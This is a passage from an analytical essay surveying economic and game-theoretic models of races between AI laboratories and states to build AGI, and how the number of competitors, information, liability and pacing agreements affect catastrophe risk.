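This exception is small because the risk was only 3% to begin with. Armstrong and colleagues thought that encouraging teams to merge would usually help, and that splitting them up would help only in very specific situations. In their model, more information about capabilities usually raises the risk, although later work on information has found more mixed results.

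In this model, only the winning team builds anything, so the repeated-chances argument doesn't apply and all the extra danger comes from how teams behave.

### A fixed pool of resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while putting more into safety makes "doom" less likely but slows the firm down.

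They find that when the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry devotes more of them to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in doom when it arrives. A single firm with all the chips could be careful without losing to anyone. If two firms split those chips, each can gain by beating the other, even though the industry as a whole gains nothing from one firm winning rather than the other. The firms therefore move chips from safety to speed.

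The paper calls the number of firms at which AGI stops being worth building, even for the firm that gets it, the critical market size. Suppose a safe AGI is worth $100 billion to the winner and doom would cost every firm the equivalent of $300 billion. If the risk of doom is 20%, the winner can expect to gain $20 billion. If more firms enter and push the risk to 30%, the winner can expect to lose $20 billion. In this example, the critical market size is the number of firms at which the risk reaches 25%.

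Firms keep racing beyond this point because they expect to lose more if a rival wins. When the risk is 30%, a firm expects to lose $90 billion if a rival builds AGI and $20 billion if it builds AGI itself. Dziuda says firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). Every firm would still prefer that nobody built AGI, which might explain why some heads of AI companies ask for regulation while investing billions.

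*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contains a similar result for two rivals deciding when to deploy AGI. A catastrophe costs both the same, whoever causes it, so its size doesn't change how much a rival gains by going first instead of second. Suppose AGI is worth $1 trillion, costs $100 billion to deploy and has a 50% chance of being safe. Going first is $400 billion better than going second, whether a catastrophe would cost each rival $5 trillion or $50 trillion. If it would cost $5 trillion, the rival that goes first still expects to lose $2.1 trillion.

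The cancellation depends on being sure that the rival will deploy an equally dangerous AGI. If a catastrophe costs $50 trillion, holding back would be the better choice if it gave even a 2% chance that nobody would deploy. At $5 trillion, the chance would have to be above 16%. The paper works this out only for two players and asserts that the result also holds for more. With more players, one group's restraint is probably less likely to stop all the others, which would make racing more attractive.

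Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. The extra resources lower the risk of doom when the market is below the critical size, because firms can increase safety as well as speed, but raise the risk when the market is above that size.

In simplified terms, safety spending helps a firm only if the firm reaches AGI, so it is worth more to a faster firm. The gain from beating rivals also grows when everyone is faster, but the value of AGI to the firm that builds it stays the same. As resources grow, that value therefore matters less by comparison. Below the critical size, it is positive and gives firms a reason to hurry, which weakens relative to safety. Above the critical size, it is negative and holds firms back, but this restraint weakens relative to the wish to beat rivals.

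Government chip subsidies could therefore make a small industry safer and a crowded one more dangerous. The effect of adding a group also depends on which group it is. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, a public project designed to put safety before speed could make private competitors more cautious. Adding such a group would lower the risk despite increasing the number of competitors.

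### The price of a month's delay

Gan calculates how much danger one more month of delay would have to prevent for a laboratory to accept the delay, and calls this amount the hurdle. The model covers a takeoff period that starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing to use for making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all of them.

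The hurdle is expressed in terms of cumulative hazard, *H*. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), which is nearly equal to *H* when *H* is small. A hurdle of 8.3% a month means a laboratory accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces cumulative hazard by at least 0.083.

To derive the hurdle, suppose *N* equal laboratories are level and one speeds up enough to finish a month earlier. Getting its reward a month sooner is worth the monthly discount rate, *r*. Its chance of winning the commercial prize also rises, because each month of head start multiplies its odds against any one rival by e^*κ*, where *κ* measures how much being early matters. That chance starts at 1/*N* and rises by about *κ*(*N* − 1)/*N*².

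The laboratory also keeps some value even if it loses. Let *π* be the prize's share of the industry's total value. The better chance of winning is then worth a fraction *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* of everything the laboratory expects to have.

Against these gains, the laboratory has to count the danger it adds. Let *V* be the hazard that the industry would add if everyone finished a month earlier. Gan assumes that each laboratory accounts for one *N*th of the industry's hazard, so speeding up alone adds only *V*/*N*. The laboratory stops speeding up when the danger equals the gain:

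*V*/*N* = *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*.

Multiplying by *N* gives the racing hurdle:

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

If a common rule set one pace for every laboratory, the hurdle would be much lower, at just *r*. All of them finishing a month earlier would not change anyone's odds of winning, and the industry would have to count the full *V*.

In Gan's example, *r* is 0.25% a month, *κ* is 7.5% a month, and the prize is worth three times what each laboratory keeps if it loses. With three laboratories, *π* is therefore 50%, and the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. With two laboratories *π* is 60%, and with four it is 43%.

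| | Hurdle per month | Computing spent on research | Takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two laboratories racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four laboratories racing | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

A fifth laboratory doesn't change the risk the other four take, because they already spend all the computing they can on research. Gan reserves the last 5% of computing for safety.

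The row for three laboratories is mostly an input. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of laboratories are judgements taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Gan assumed that laboratories spend half their computing on research and then chose *κ* so that three racing laboratories would do so. The other rows are the model's predictions of how the outcome changes from that starting point.

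The comparison between two and three laboratories depends on these choices. If finishing early mattered half as much, the risk with three laboratories would be 49%, slightly lower than the risk with two in the table. A government that could not reduce the number of competitors might therefore achieve as much by making winning less important. Gan also tries a lower starting risk of 25%. A common rule then reduces it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

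The model also depends on researchers using extra time to make AI safer. In the main example, an extra year of safety research reduces the danger at every later stage by about 64%. If researchers learned nothing from the delay, slower progress would only expose everyone to dangerous AI for longer, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. Having fewer laboratories is safer in this model because they move more slowly and so learn more before reaching each level of capability.

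### Danger that grows with each laboratory

In the table, the total danger at a given pace is the same however many laboratories there are. Adding a fourth laboratory therefore reduces the danger from each of the others from a third of the total to a quarter. This separates the effect of competition from the effect of having more chances for something to go wrong, but it is an odd assumption, because a new laboratory would not make anyone else's AI safer.

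Gan therefore also fixes the danger each laboratory adds at a third of the total for three laboratories. The hurdle becomes 3*r* + 3*κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*, which is 7.5% for two laboratories, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Competition is then fiercest with three laboratories, and each laboratory becomes a little more careful as more join.

The total risk still rises with each laboratory added, from one to five. Whether there are two laboratories or five, they face the same hurdle and so develop AI at the same pace, but five produce two and a half times as much hazard. If two laboratories at that pace had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, five would have an 82% chance. The argument from repeated chances explains all of that difference.

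Each new group in Gan's model also brings its own computing power, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors divide a fixed amount among the groups. Reality is somewhere in between, since a new group takes some chips from existing groups, but its investors also pay for chips that nobody would otherwise have built.

### Why full publication removes the race

If every laboratory published its findings on how to make AI more capable as soon as it had them, all the laboratories would work from the same knowledge and finish together. Extra research would not improve anyone's chance of winning the prize, so the hurdle would no longer depend on the contest.

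Publication also makes each laboratory count all the danger its research adds. Suppose one laboratory does enough extra research to bring the shared frontier forward by a day. It gains a day of discounting, but every laboratory's AI becomes more dangerous by a day's worth of *V*. The laboratory therefore compares *r* with the full *V*, as it would under a common rule, and the number of laboratories no longer appears in the hurdle. The result is the first row of the table, with a takeoff of 69 months and a 6% risk.

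Removing only the contest would achieve most of this. If three laboratories kept their findings secret but a lottery decided who won the prize, takeoff would last 55 months and the risk would be 12%. The laboratories would still go somewhat too fast, because each would count only a third of the danger.

Real publication is far less complete than this. If a laboratory releases its findings six months late, it keeps a six-month head start, and laboratories have good reason to keep their best ideas secret. Publishing a model's weights does not necessarily reveal how to build the next one. Gan also leaves out that foreign groups can read what domestic ones publish. Some newcomers might use others' findings without publishing their own. Still, the result shows that openness can reduce the incentive to race, though people often worry that it does the opposite.

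### When two rivals are the worst number

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached a different conclusion about the number of developers a year before he co-wrote the model with the fixed pool of resources. In the 2025 model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI stronger in a contest between the developers, but also more likely to cross an unknown threshold and kill everyone. The risk depends only on the developer with the loosest restrictions.

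All the developers end up with the same restrictions. A developer that was stricter than its rivals would weaken its own AI without making anybody safer. The developer that most wants to win determines how loose the restrictions are, because it gains the most from loosening them further.

A single developer has nobody to beat, so it takes no unnecessary risk. Each developer takes the most risk when there are two, and less as more join. With more rivals, a slight loosening of restrictions adds less to a developer's chance of winning, but its own death is just as bad for it however many others die. The result requires that no developer values winning more than it fears a catastrophe. It also describes only the safest equilibrium. In another, everyone drops all restrictions, because a developer gains nothing by keeping its own if the rest have dropped theirs.

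Suppose winning is a tenth as valuable as a catastrophe is bad, and restrictions that are 5% looser give a developer about four times the odds of beating each rival. By Polborn's formula, the chance of catastrophe is 42% with two developers, 32% with five and 21% with ten. But the formula only rules out gains from loosening restrictions slightly. When there are many rivals, a developer could gain by loosening its restrictions a lot and getting far ahead of everyone. If the developers' restrictions have to be loose enough to remove that gain too, the risk is about 38% with five developers and 34% with ten, so adding rivals still lowers the risk, but by much less.

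A larger field is also more likely to include a developer who is unusually keen to win. If one of the five developers valued the prize twice as much as the others, the risk would be about 54%, higher than with two ordinary developers. Polborn's result holds the keenest developer's desire to win constant, so it does not cover this case.

Polborn and Gan disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In Gan's example, finishing a month early raises a laboratory's expected winnings by 2.25% with two laboratories, 2.5% with three and 2.25% with five, so the reward for speed hardly changes. The hurdle rises mainly because each laboratory accounts for a smaller part of the total danger as the field grows. In Polborn's model, by contrast, the developer with the loosest restrictions always counts all the danger it adds.

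How careful a laboratory is therefore depends heavily on how it thinks about its own contribution to the risk. A laboratory that believes its AI could kill everyone, including its own staff, has little reason to become less careful just because it has nine competitors. But its caution will seem nearly pointless if it believes that somebody else will probably cause the catastrophe anyway, and that belief seems more tempting when there are ten groups than when there are two.

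### Where the number comes from

No group in these models can win by being safer, so the models leave out any race to the top. Most of them, including those by Armstrong and colleagues, Polborn and Gan, also fix the number of groups before working out what the groups do. In those models, the pace of progress and belief that AGI is near therefore cannot change how many groups compete, and the danger cannot discourage any group from entering.

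The raffle contest from earlier can supply part of this missing step. With AGI five years away and an entry cost of $20 billion, one group entered when belief in success was 1%. A single laboratory in Gan's model has the same hurdle as under a common rule, so the risk during takeoff is 6%. When belief was 30%, nine groups entered, but the contest left out the danger. In Gan's model, a race among four or more laboratories has an 81% chance of causing a catastrophe that would destroy the prize. Including that risk lowers the expected prize from $1.8 trillion to about $350 billion, and only four groups enter.

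Danger therefore deters more than half of the groups, but the risk is 81% with either four groups or nine. Most of the increase in risk comes from the first few entrants. This calculation combines two different contests and relies on all of Gan's assumptions, so the percentages are only illustrative. It also assumes that groups know the risk, and more would enter if they underestimated it.

Sudden progress could make a group more careful by putting it far ahead. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes every precaution if it knows that its lead in capability is at least as large as its enmity. But sudden progress would also leave less time to learn how to make AI safe. When Gan shortens the full-speed takeoff from 36 months to 9 and keeps the full-speed risk at 75%, the lowest risk that a common rule can achieve rises from 3.8% to 9.8%.

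## What groups know about their rivals and how near the finish seems

A laboratory that is far ahead has time to be careful, but it will take that time only if it knows it is far ahead. Groups' beliefs about their rivals and about how soon the race will end can change how carefully they work, even if their number, skill and technology stay the same.

### Near and distant finishes

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, studied how the distance to the finish affects safety. In their model, two teams need *W* steps of work to reach AI supremacy, which is worth a prize *B*. At each step, a team either follows safety precautions, at a cost *c*, or skips them and works *s* times as fast. The teams also sell products along the way, splitting a market benefit *b* at each step in proportion to their speed.

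A team that always skips precautions has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out all its gains. For a team that skips them half the time, the probability is *p*/2. In the main example, *s* is 1.5, *c* is 1 and *b* is 4. If nobody catches teams that skip precautions, then before counting the prize and the risk of disaster, a team gains the following amounts from one step.

| | Rival is safe | Rival skips precautions |
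|---|---|---|
| Team is safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Team skips precautions | 2.4 | 2 |

The 100 teams race in pairs and tend to copy whoever has been doing better, rather than working out the best plan. Some teams are always safe, some never are, and conditional teams start out safe and then do whatever their rival did at the previous step.

When the finish is near, the prize matters far more than the market. Two safe teams can each expect half the prize. Two unsafe teams can too, but they get there *s* times as fast and keep their winnings with probability 1 − *p*. The model counts payoffs per step, so both teams are better off being safe if 1 > *s*(1 − *p*), which means

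*p* > 1 − 1/*s*,

or 33% in the example.

Safety does not spread until the risk is much higher than that. A safe team gets half the prize against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, and it gets there faster. If a team meets both kinds of rival equally often, safety pays better only if

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*),

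or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, all the teams would do better if everyone were safe, but those that skip precautions win out. Conditional teams cannot prevent this, because the half-step they lose at the start is enough to lose them the prize.

When the finish is distant, the prize adds almost nothing to each step, so market income decides which teams do well. A conditional team loses a little at the first step and then matches its rival. With no monitoring, conditional safety spreads when the risk of disaster is above 25%, and unconditional safety spreads only when it is above 64%. The 25% threshold somewhat favors conditional safety because the model assumes that a conditional team bears no risk of disaster when it skips precautions in retaliation. If it bore the same risk as its rival, the threshold would be 50%.

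Which regime applies depends on whether the prize per step, *B*/*W*, is much larger or much smaller than *b*. With a prize of 10,000, a 75% risk of disaster and no monitoring, the formulas imply that conditional safety starts to win out when the finish is about 310 steps away. At a 60% risk, that threshold rises to about 2,900 steps. In simulations with the 75% risk, Han and colleagues found that teams that always skip precautions made up 81% of the population on average when the finish was 100 steps away, but only 13–20% when it was a million steps away.

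Teams in this model know the true distance to AGI. If real groups have to guess it, a new guess could move them from one regime to the other even if the technology stayed the same. Han and colleagues warn that advertising AGI as imminent might speed up the race and lead groups to take fewer precautions.

The model assumes that a disaster harms only the team that causes it, which is an important mismatch with AGI. When the risk is below 33%, skipping precautions counts as better for everyone because the teams finish sooner. That could be reasonable for a product that might fail, but not for one that might kill bystanders. The model's 100 teams copying one another also seem more like start-ups than like three to five leading laboratories. Having more teams in each race makes things worse. With five teams per race, the risk would have to be above 94% before safety spread.

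### How much a small lead is worth

Nearness can also change how much groups expect to gain from being slightly ahead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes a state much more likely to win. They adapt the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team's performance is its capability minus its safety level and the best performer always wins. In their version, a state whose performance is *k* points better than its rival's wins with probability

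1/(1 + e^(−*mk*)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 points gives a state a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 2, 65% if it is 6 and 88% if it is 20.

A race is less decisive while researchers are still searching for an idea that works, because luck plays a large part. It is more decisive if the new technology extends one they already know how to build. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that states which expect rapid progress, or feel sure of the main technical facts, probably believe that decisiveness, *m*, is high. Danger generally rises with *m*, because cutting corners then adds more to the chance of winning.

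The atomic bomb is one example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the estimates were good enough for the Americans to forecast how long the work would take. The Americans then spent far more, kept their results secret and eventually tested a bomb even though some physicists still worried it might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States had also entered the war in the meantime, which would have made it hurry anyway.

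### When knowledge of rivals helps

The effect of information depends on decisiveness (*m*). In the paper's main example, capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, so each state considers a rival's victory almost as bad as a disaster. If neither state knows even its own capability, both take every precaution as long as *m* is below about 5. The risk of disaster is about 5% when *m* is 6 and 20% when the best performer always wins.

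A state that knows only its own capability may gamble if it learns that it is weak. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that such private knowledge is never safer than complete ignorance.

Making both capabilities public can raise or lower the risk. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are level cut corners to get ahead. In the example, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. So Armstrong and colleagues' finding that more information usually raises the risk holds only in fairly decisive races. Even then the difference can be small. When the best performer always wins, their formulas give a risk of about 49% with either private or public knowledge.

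When luck matters more, two evenly matched rivals who know each other's strength can see that cutting corners would gain them little, so they quickly become more careful. A weak state that doesn't know how strong its rival is has less reason to change, because the rival may be another weak state that it could beat.

During the Cold War, the United States sped up both when it misjudged Soviet progress and when it could see that progress clearly. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that it was far behind, and the United States rushed to build missiles of its own. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to their 40. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, showed everyone that the two countries were close. President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority, but after Sputnik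 he hurried the American programme, which launched a satellite four months later.

The missile case only partly supports the model. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning that it was ten times ahead. The model predicts that competition should ease at that point.

These results assume that only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. If the loser's technology contributes half of the danger, each state can benefit from the other's precautions and has less reason to take its own. In the example where capabilities are unknown and the best performer always wins, this raises the risk from 20% to 56%. Shared danger seems closer to what would happen if progress were gradual, because several groups would then have powerful AI by the end.

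Anyone can test an AI developer's released models today, but rivals see its stronger internal models only after a delay. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this delay in its model. Gan notes that hidden capabilities also make an agreed pace harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's work.

A group that knows it is behind will not necessarily take risks. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between states, a follower waits until it catches up before using a risky technology if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if the follower is not very capable.

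### A race between people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people into a race much like the one in Han's earlier model. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company competing with one other company. In every round, each company chose either Safe, which moved it forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it forward 1.5 steps. The companies also earned points, in the amounts shown in the table above.

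The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, which makes nine rounds on average. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

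Participants chose Unsafe about 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The results did not match either of the researchers' predictions, made before collecting any data, that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60% and that people who liked gambling would choose differently from those who did not. The researchers added the 10% version later, and 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. Some of the difference between those two versions may therefore come from who took part.

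The best predictor of a participant's choice was what the rival had just done. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, which is the difference between a 50% chance and a 70% chance. A second analysis allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that analysis, among participants who had just played Safe, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high after a rival's Unsafe choice, a difference that could be due to chance.

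The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out participants' first choices. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead seemed slightly more likely to choose it again. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

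The rules gave participants a strong reason to get just slightly ahead. Against a rival who always played Safe, a participant in the 60% version could win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe once in nine rounds. Doing so carried only a 7% risk of a setback and raised the participant's expected earnings from 59 points to 103. The game was therefore a race with a near finish in which a very small lead could decide the winner. The researchers did not vary the distance to the finish or the number of rivals, so the experiment cannot test whether people become less careful as the finish approaches.

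The experiment also differs greatly from competition between AI companies. Participants risked a few pounds, and a setback hurt nobody else. They could see exactly what their rival chose in each round, while an AI company usually has to guess how thoroughly its rivals test their models. I think the experiment is modest evidence that people match risky behaviour they can see.

 Records of how long companies tested their models before and after a rival's release would be better evidence about the companies themselves.

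### Two states and a shared catastrophe

One might expect the fear of a catastrophe to make everyone more careful as AGI approaches. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan argues that it would not. Two states decide whether to deploy AGI or let the other go first. AGI is worth *V*, costs *I* to deploy and has a probability *π* of being safe. If it is unsafe, each state loses *D*. The state that goes second gets a share *S* of the benefits. The first state can therefore expect

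(1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*,

and the second can expect

*SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The shared expected loss drops out, so going first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*).

In the earlier example, deployment costs $100 billion and AGI has a 50% chance of being safe. If the second state gets nothing, each state wants to go first once AGI is worth more than $200 billion. But if a catastrophe would cost each of them $5 trillion, going first has a positive expected value only when AGI is worth more than $5.2 trillion. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A catastrophe ten times as costly would raise the top of the range to about $50 trillion without changing the bottom.

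Tan therefore doubts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would slow the race by itself. It might persuade both states that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but that changes only *D*. It could even speed up the race if each state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose a state thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has 40%. Going first then reduces its expected loss from a catastrophe by $500 billion, five times the cost of deployment, so the state would go first even if AGI were worth nothing to it.

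However, an accident could also persuade both states that AGI is less likely to be safe, and that probability, *π*, still affects whether they want to go first. If their estimate fell from 50% to 10%, AGI would have to be worth $1 trillion before either wanted to go first. An accident could therefore slow the race somewhat even in Tan's model. It could slow the race more if it made each state less sure that the other would deploy.

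Tan proposes two ways to change the incentives. One makes the state that builds AGI first liable for an extra penalty if its AGI is unsafe. The other is a windfall clause, an agreement to share the benefits with the state that comes second. The table applies the formulas to the same example.

| Change to the example | Value of AGI above which a state wants to go first |
|---|---|
| None | $200 billion |
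| Catastrophe costs ten times as much | $200 billion |
| Chance of safety falls to 10% | $1 trillion |
| Extra liability of $1 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| Extra liability of $10 trillion | $10.2 trillion |
| Second state gets 25% of the benefits | $400 billion |
| Second state gets 40% | $1 trillion |
| Second state gets 49% | $10 trillion |

For a state to take into account the harm to both sides, its liability has to be twice what a catastrophe would cost one of them, or $10 trillion here. Tan accepts that nobody could pay this much. There might also be no survivors to collect it. He suggests that developers deposit a smaller sum in advance and forfeit it if they deploy AGI without a safety certificate. This would work best for accidents that people survive. A windfall clause wouldn't require such large sums, but a state with a dominant AGI might refuse to share the windfall.

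Better monitoring could help while AGI is still far off, because a state that can verify that its rival is years from AGI has no reason to hurry. But when AGI is close, a state might learn from monitoring that it is about to lose, and it might then deploy an unsafe system in desperation.

### Whether the winner takes everything

Tan assumes that the state that comes second gets almost nothing, which is far from certain. The best Chinese models are only months behind the leading American ones, and a state that could copy AGI within a year might keep much of its power and income. But the table shows that even if the second state got a quarter of the benefits, both would still want to go first once AGI was worth $400 billion. The incentive to go first disappears only when the shares are nearly equal.

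It matters more whether a state can reduce the danger by holding back. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, or pause to make their AI completely safe. A state that pauses makes the winner's AI less likely to be unsafe, so the severity of a catastrophe now affects its choice between racing and pausing.

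The table gives the thresholds for two equally capable states. A threshold of 2 means a state should pause if a catastrophe would be more than twice as bad as a safe victory would be good.

| | Threshold if the rival pauses | Threshold if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Loser gets nothing | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser gets 30% of the benefits | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Loser gets nothing, and the outcome is twice as uncertain | 0.8 | 2.2 |

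In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, halving *m* from 10 to 5 doubles the uncertainty. This lowers the thresholds for holding back at least as much as letting the loser keep 30% of the benefits. States that become sure they know how to build superintelligence would therefore have to fear catastrophe much more before they held back.

The paper's assumption that a pause makes AI completely safe favours restraint, because states would have less reason to pause if doing so only reduced the risk. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

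### News that AGI is near

A new group needs years to become competitive, but an existing laboratory can shorten a safety test the same week it hears that a rival is close to AGI. News that AGI is near can therefore raise the risk before any new group enters the race.

METR's finding in November 2026 that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic was news of this kind. The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues predicts that rivals would cut corners if they concluded that they were still close to Anthropic and that small leads now mattered more, but would compete less if they concluded that they were too far behind to catch up. With three to five groups in the leading tier, most of them probably thought they were still close. The model's prediction is not evidence, however, that any laboratory tested its systems less.

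The same news can also make people more afraid of a catastrophe, and in the model by Roussel and colleagues, enough fear makes a pause worthwhile. A forecast that AGI will arrive within two years gives laboratories a reason to hurry, but evidence that nobody yet knows how to control it is a reason to wait, particularly if they think their rivals have seen and believed that evidence.

Forecasters could try to avoid the problem by keeping short timelines to themselves, but this would probably not slow the leading laboratories much, because they see their own progress before anyone else does. Silence would mainly leave governments and the public with less time to prepare.

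## Whether fewer groups can coordinate more easily

A small number of groups should find it easier to agree on a slower pace or a shared safety rule, because there are fewer parties to persuade and monitor. If every pair of groups needed an arrangement to verify each other's work, three groups would need 3 arrangements, five would need 10 and forty would need 780. A common inspector would reduce the number to one inspection per group, but every group would have to trust the inspector.

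Adding members to an agreement also makes it more likely that someone will break it. If each group has a 90% chance of keeping its word, independently of the others, the chance that they all keep it is 73% for three groups, 59% for five and 35% for ten.

Economists use similar reasoning to explain why industries with few companies are better at fixing prices. In the textbook model, *n* equal companies share a profit in every period as long as they all keep to the deal. A company that cheats takes the whole profit once, after which the deal collapses and nobody earns anything. Let *δ* be the value a company puts on a dollar in the next period. Keeping the deal is then worth (1/*n*)/(1 − *δ*) of one period's profit, which is at least as good as cheating if

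*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

To sustain an agreement, two companies need a *δ* (the weight they give to future profits relative to present ones) of at least 0.5, three need 0.67, four need 0.75 and ten need 0.9. In a race to AGI, *δ* depends partly on how likely the race is to still be going when the others discover a breach. If they need six months to notice it, and there is a 30% chance that somebody will have built AGI by then, *δ* is at most 0.7, so at most three groups could keep an agreement. The model leaves out the risk of catastrophe, which would give every group another reason to hold back.

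### OpenAI's case for short timelines

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI wrote that many of its staff thought the safest future was one in which AGI arrives soon and takeoff is slow. It called short timelines "more amenable to coordination" and expected them to slow takeoff because a newly invented AGI would have fewer spare chips to suddenly run on.

OpenAI did not explain why coordination would be easier. The most likely reason is that few rivals would have had time to enter. In the earlier example with a window for new entrants, three groups were competing if AGI arrived one year after belief spread, and fifteen if it arrived after five years. Eli Tyre argues that more groups become able to build AGI over time, which also implies that an agreement gets harder to reach the longer it is delayed.

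The claim suited OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT three months earlier and wanted to keep moving quickly. Short timelines also leave little time to negotiate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, five years after President Kennedy warned in March 1963 that many more countries could soon have nuclear weapons. In the price-fixing model, *δ* is lower when a race may end soon, which makes cheating more tempting for any number of groups.

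Belief that AGI is near adds competing groups, which makes an agreement harder to reach, but it also gives those groups a reason to want one. A world with few groups may also be one in which few people take AGI seriously, and they would see little reason to coordinate. When many people expect AGI soon, the danger can become common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it and knows that the others know. A laboratory that slows down can then hope that its rivals will do the same. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites a statement from July 2026 in which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slower pace. Signing a statement is much easier than delaying a model, but it is hard to imagine so many employees signing one when AGI seemed remote.

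### Two firms and a safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published in September 2026, asks when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. In its model, two firms can each change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research raises a capability threshold at a fixed rate, *g*, which is a fraction of the firms' full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits could happen at any moment. A pause does not remove this danger until the threshold catches up, because the dangerous system already exists.

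A year of progress at full speed raises a firm's profits at a rate *α* and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. The firms are "pacing" if they advance together exactly as fast as the threshold. In the simplest version, the risk of disaster is *h* per year however far above the threshold the leader is.

If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) a year. When *h* is below this amount, both prefer to race, and an agreement to pace cannot last because either firm could do better by racing alone.

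A leader whose rival will race regardless loses (1 − *g*)*α* in profit growth for each year it spends pacing, because it gives up part of its lead, but it avoids a risk of *h*. If *h* is greater than (1 − *g*)*α*, the leader gains by pacing for a while even without cooperation, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Between these two values, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone if it expects the other to keep racing.

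The table shows an example in which *α* is 40%, *β* is 25%, the discount rate is 20% and safety research advances at half of full speed. These values put the boundaries at 7.5% and 20% a year. The last two columns show how long two firms that are level would wait for safety to catch up before preferring to race on, and how long a firm could hide its progress before pacing broke down.

| Yearly risk above the threshold | Stable outcomes if progress is visible | Longest wait for safety | Longest delay in seeing a rival's progress |
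|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Racing | None | None |
| 8% | Racing or pacing | 3 months | 4 months |
| 10% | Racing or pacing | 13 months | 20 months |
| 15% | Racing or pacing | 30 months | 6 years |
| 25% | Pacing | 44 months | Any |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an agreement may have to come early. At a yearly risk of 10%, two firms a year ahead of safety research would stop and wait for it to catch up. If that took two years, both would keep racing, although they would have been glad to pace themselves if they had started sooner.

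Faster safety research would make pacing easier. If it advanced at 80% of full speed, the boundaries would fall to 3% and 8%, because the firms would give up less by keeping to its pace. A belief that AGI will be very profitable makes pacing harder, because it raises *α*. News that AGI is near could therefore make pacing easier or harder, depending on whether it raises people's estimates of the danger more than those of the profits.

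Hidden progress weakens pacing because a firm can build a lead before anyone reacts. Suppose a firm releases its models a year after building them, and rivals see only the released models. If the firm secretly races for that year, it gains half a year of full-speed progress on a rival that is pacing. Once the rival finds out, it can race too, but only at full speed, so it never closes the gap. Fear of starting a race may therefore not deter a firm that would stay ahead in it.

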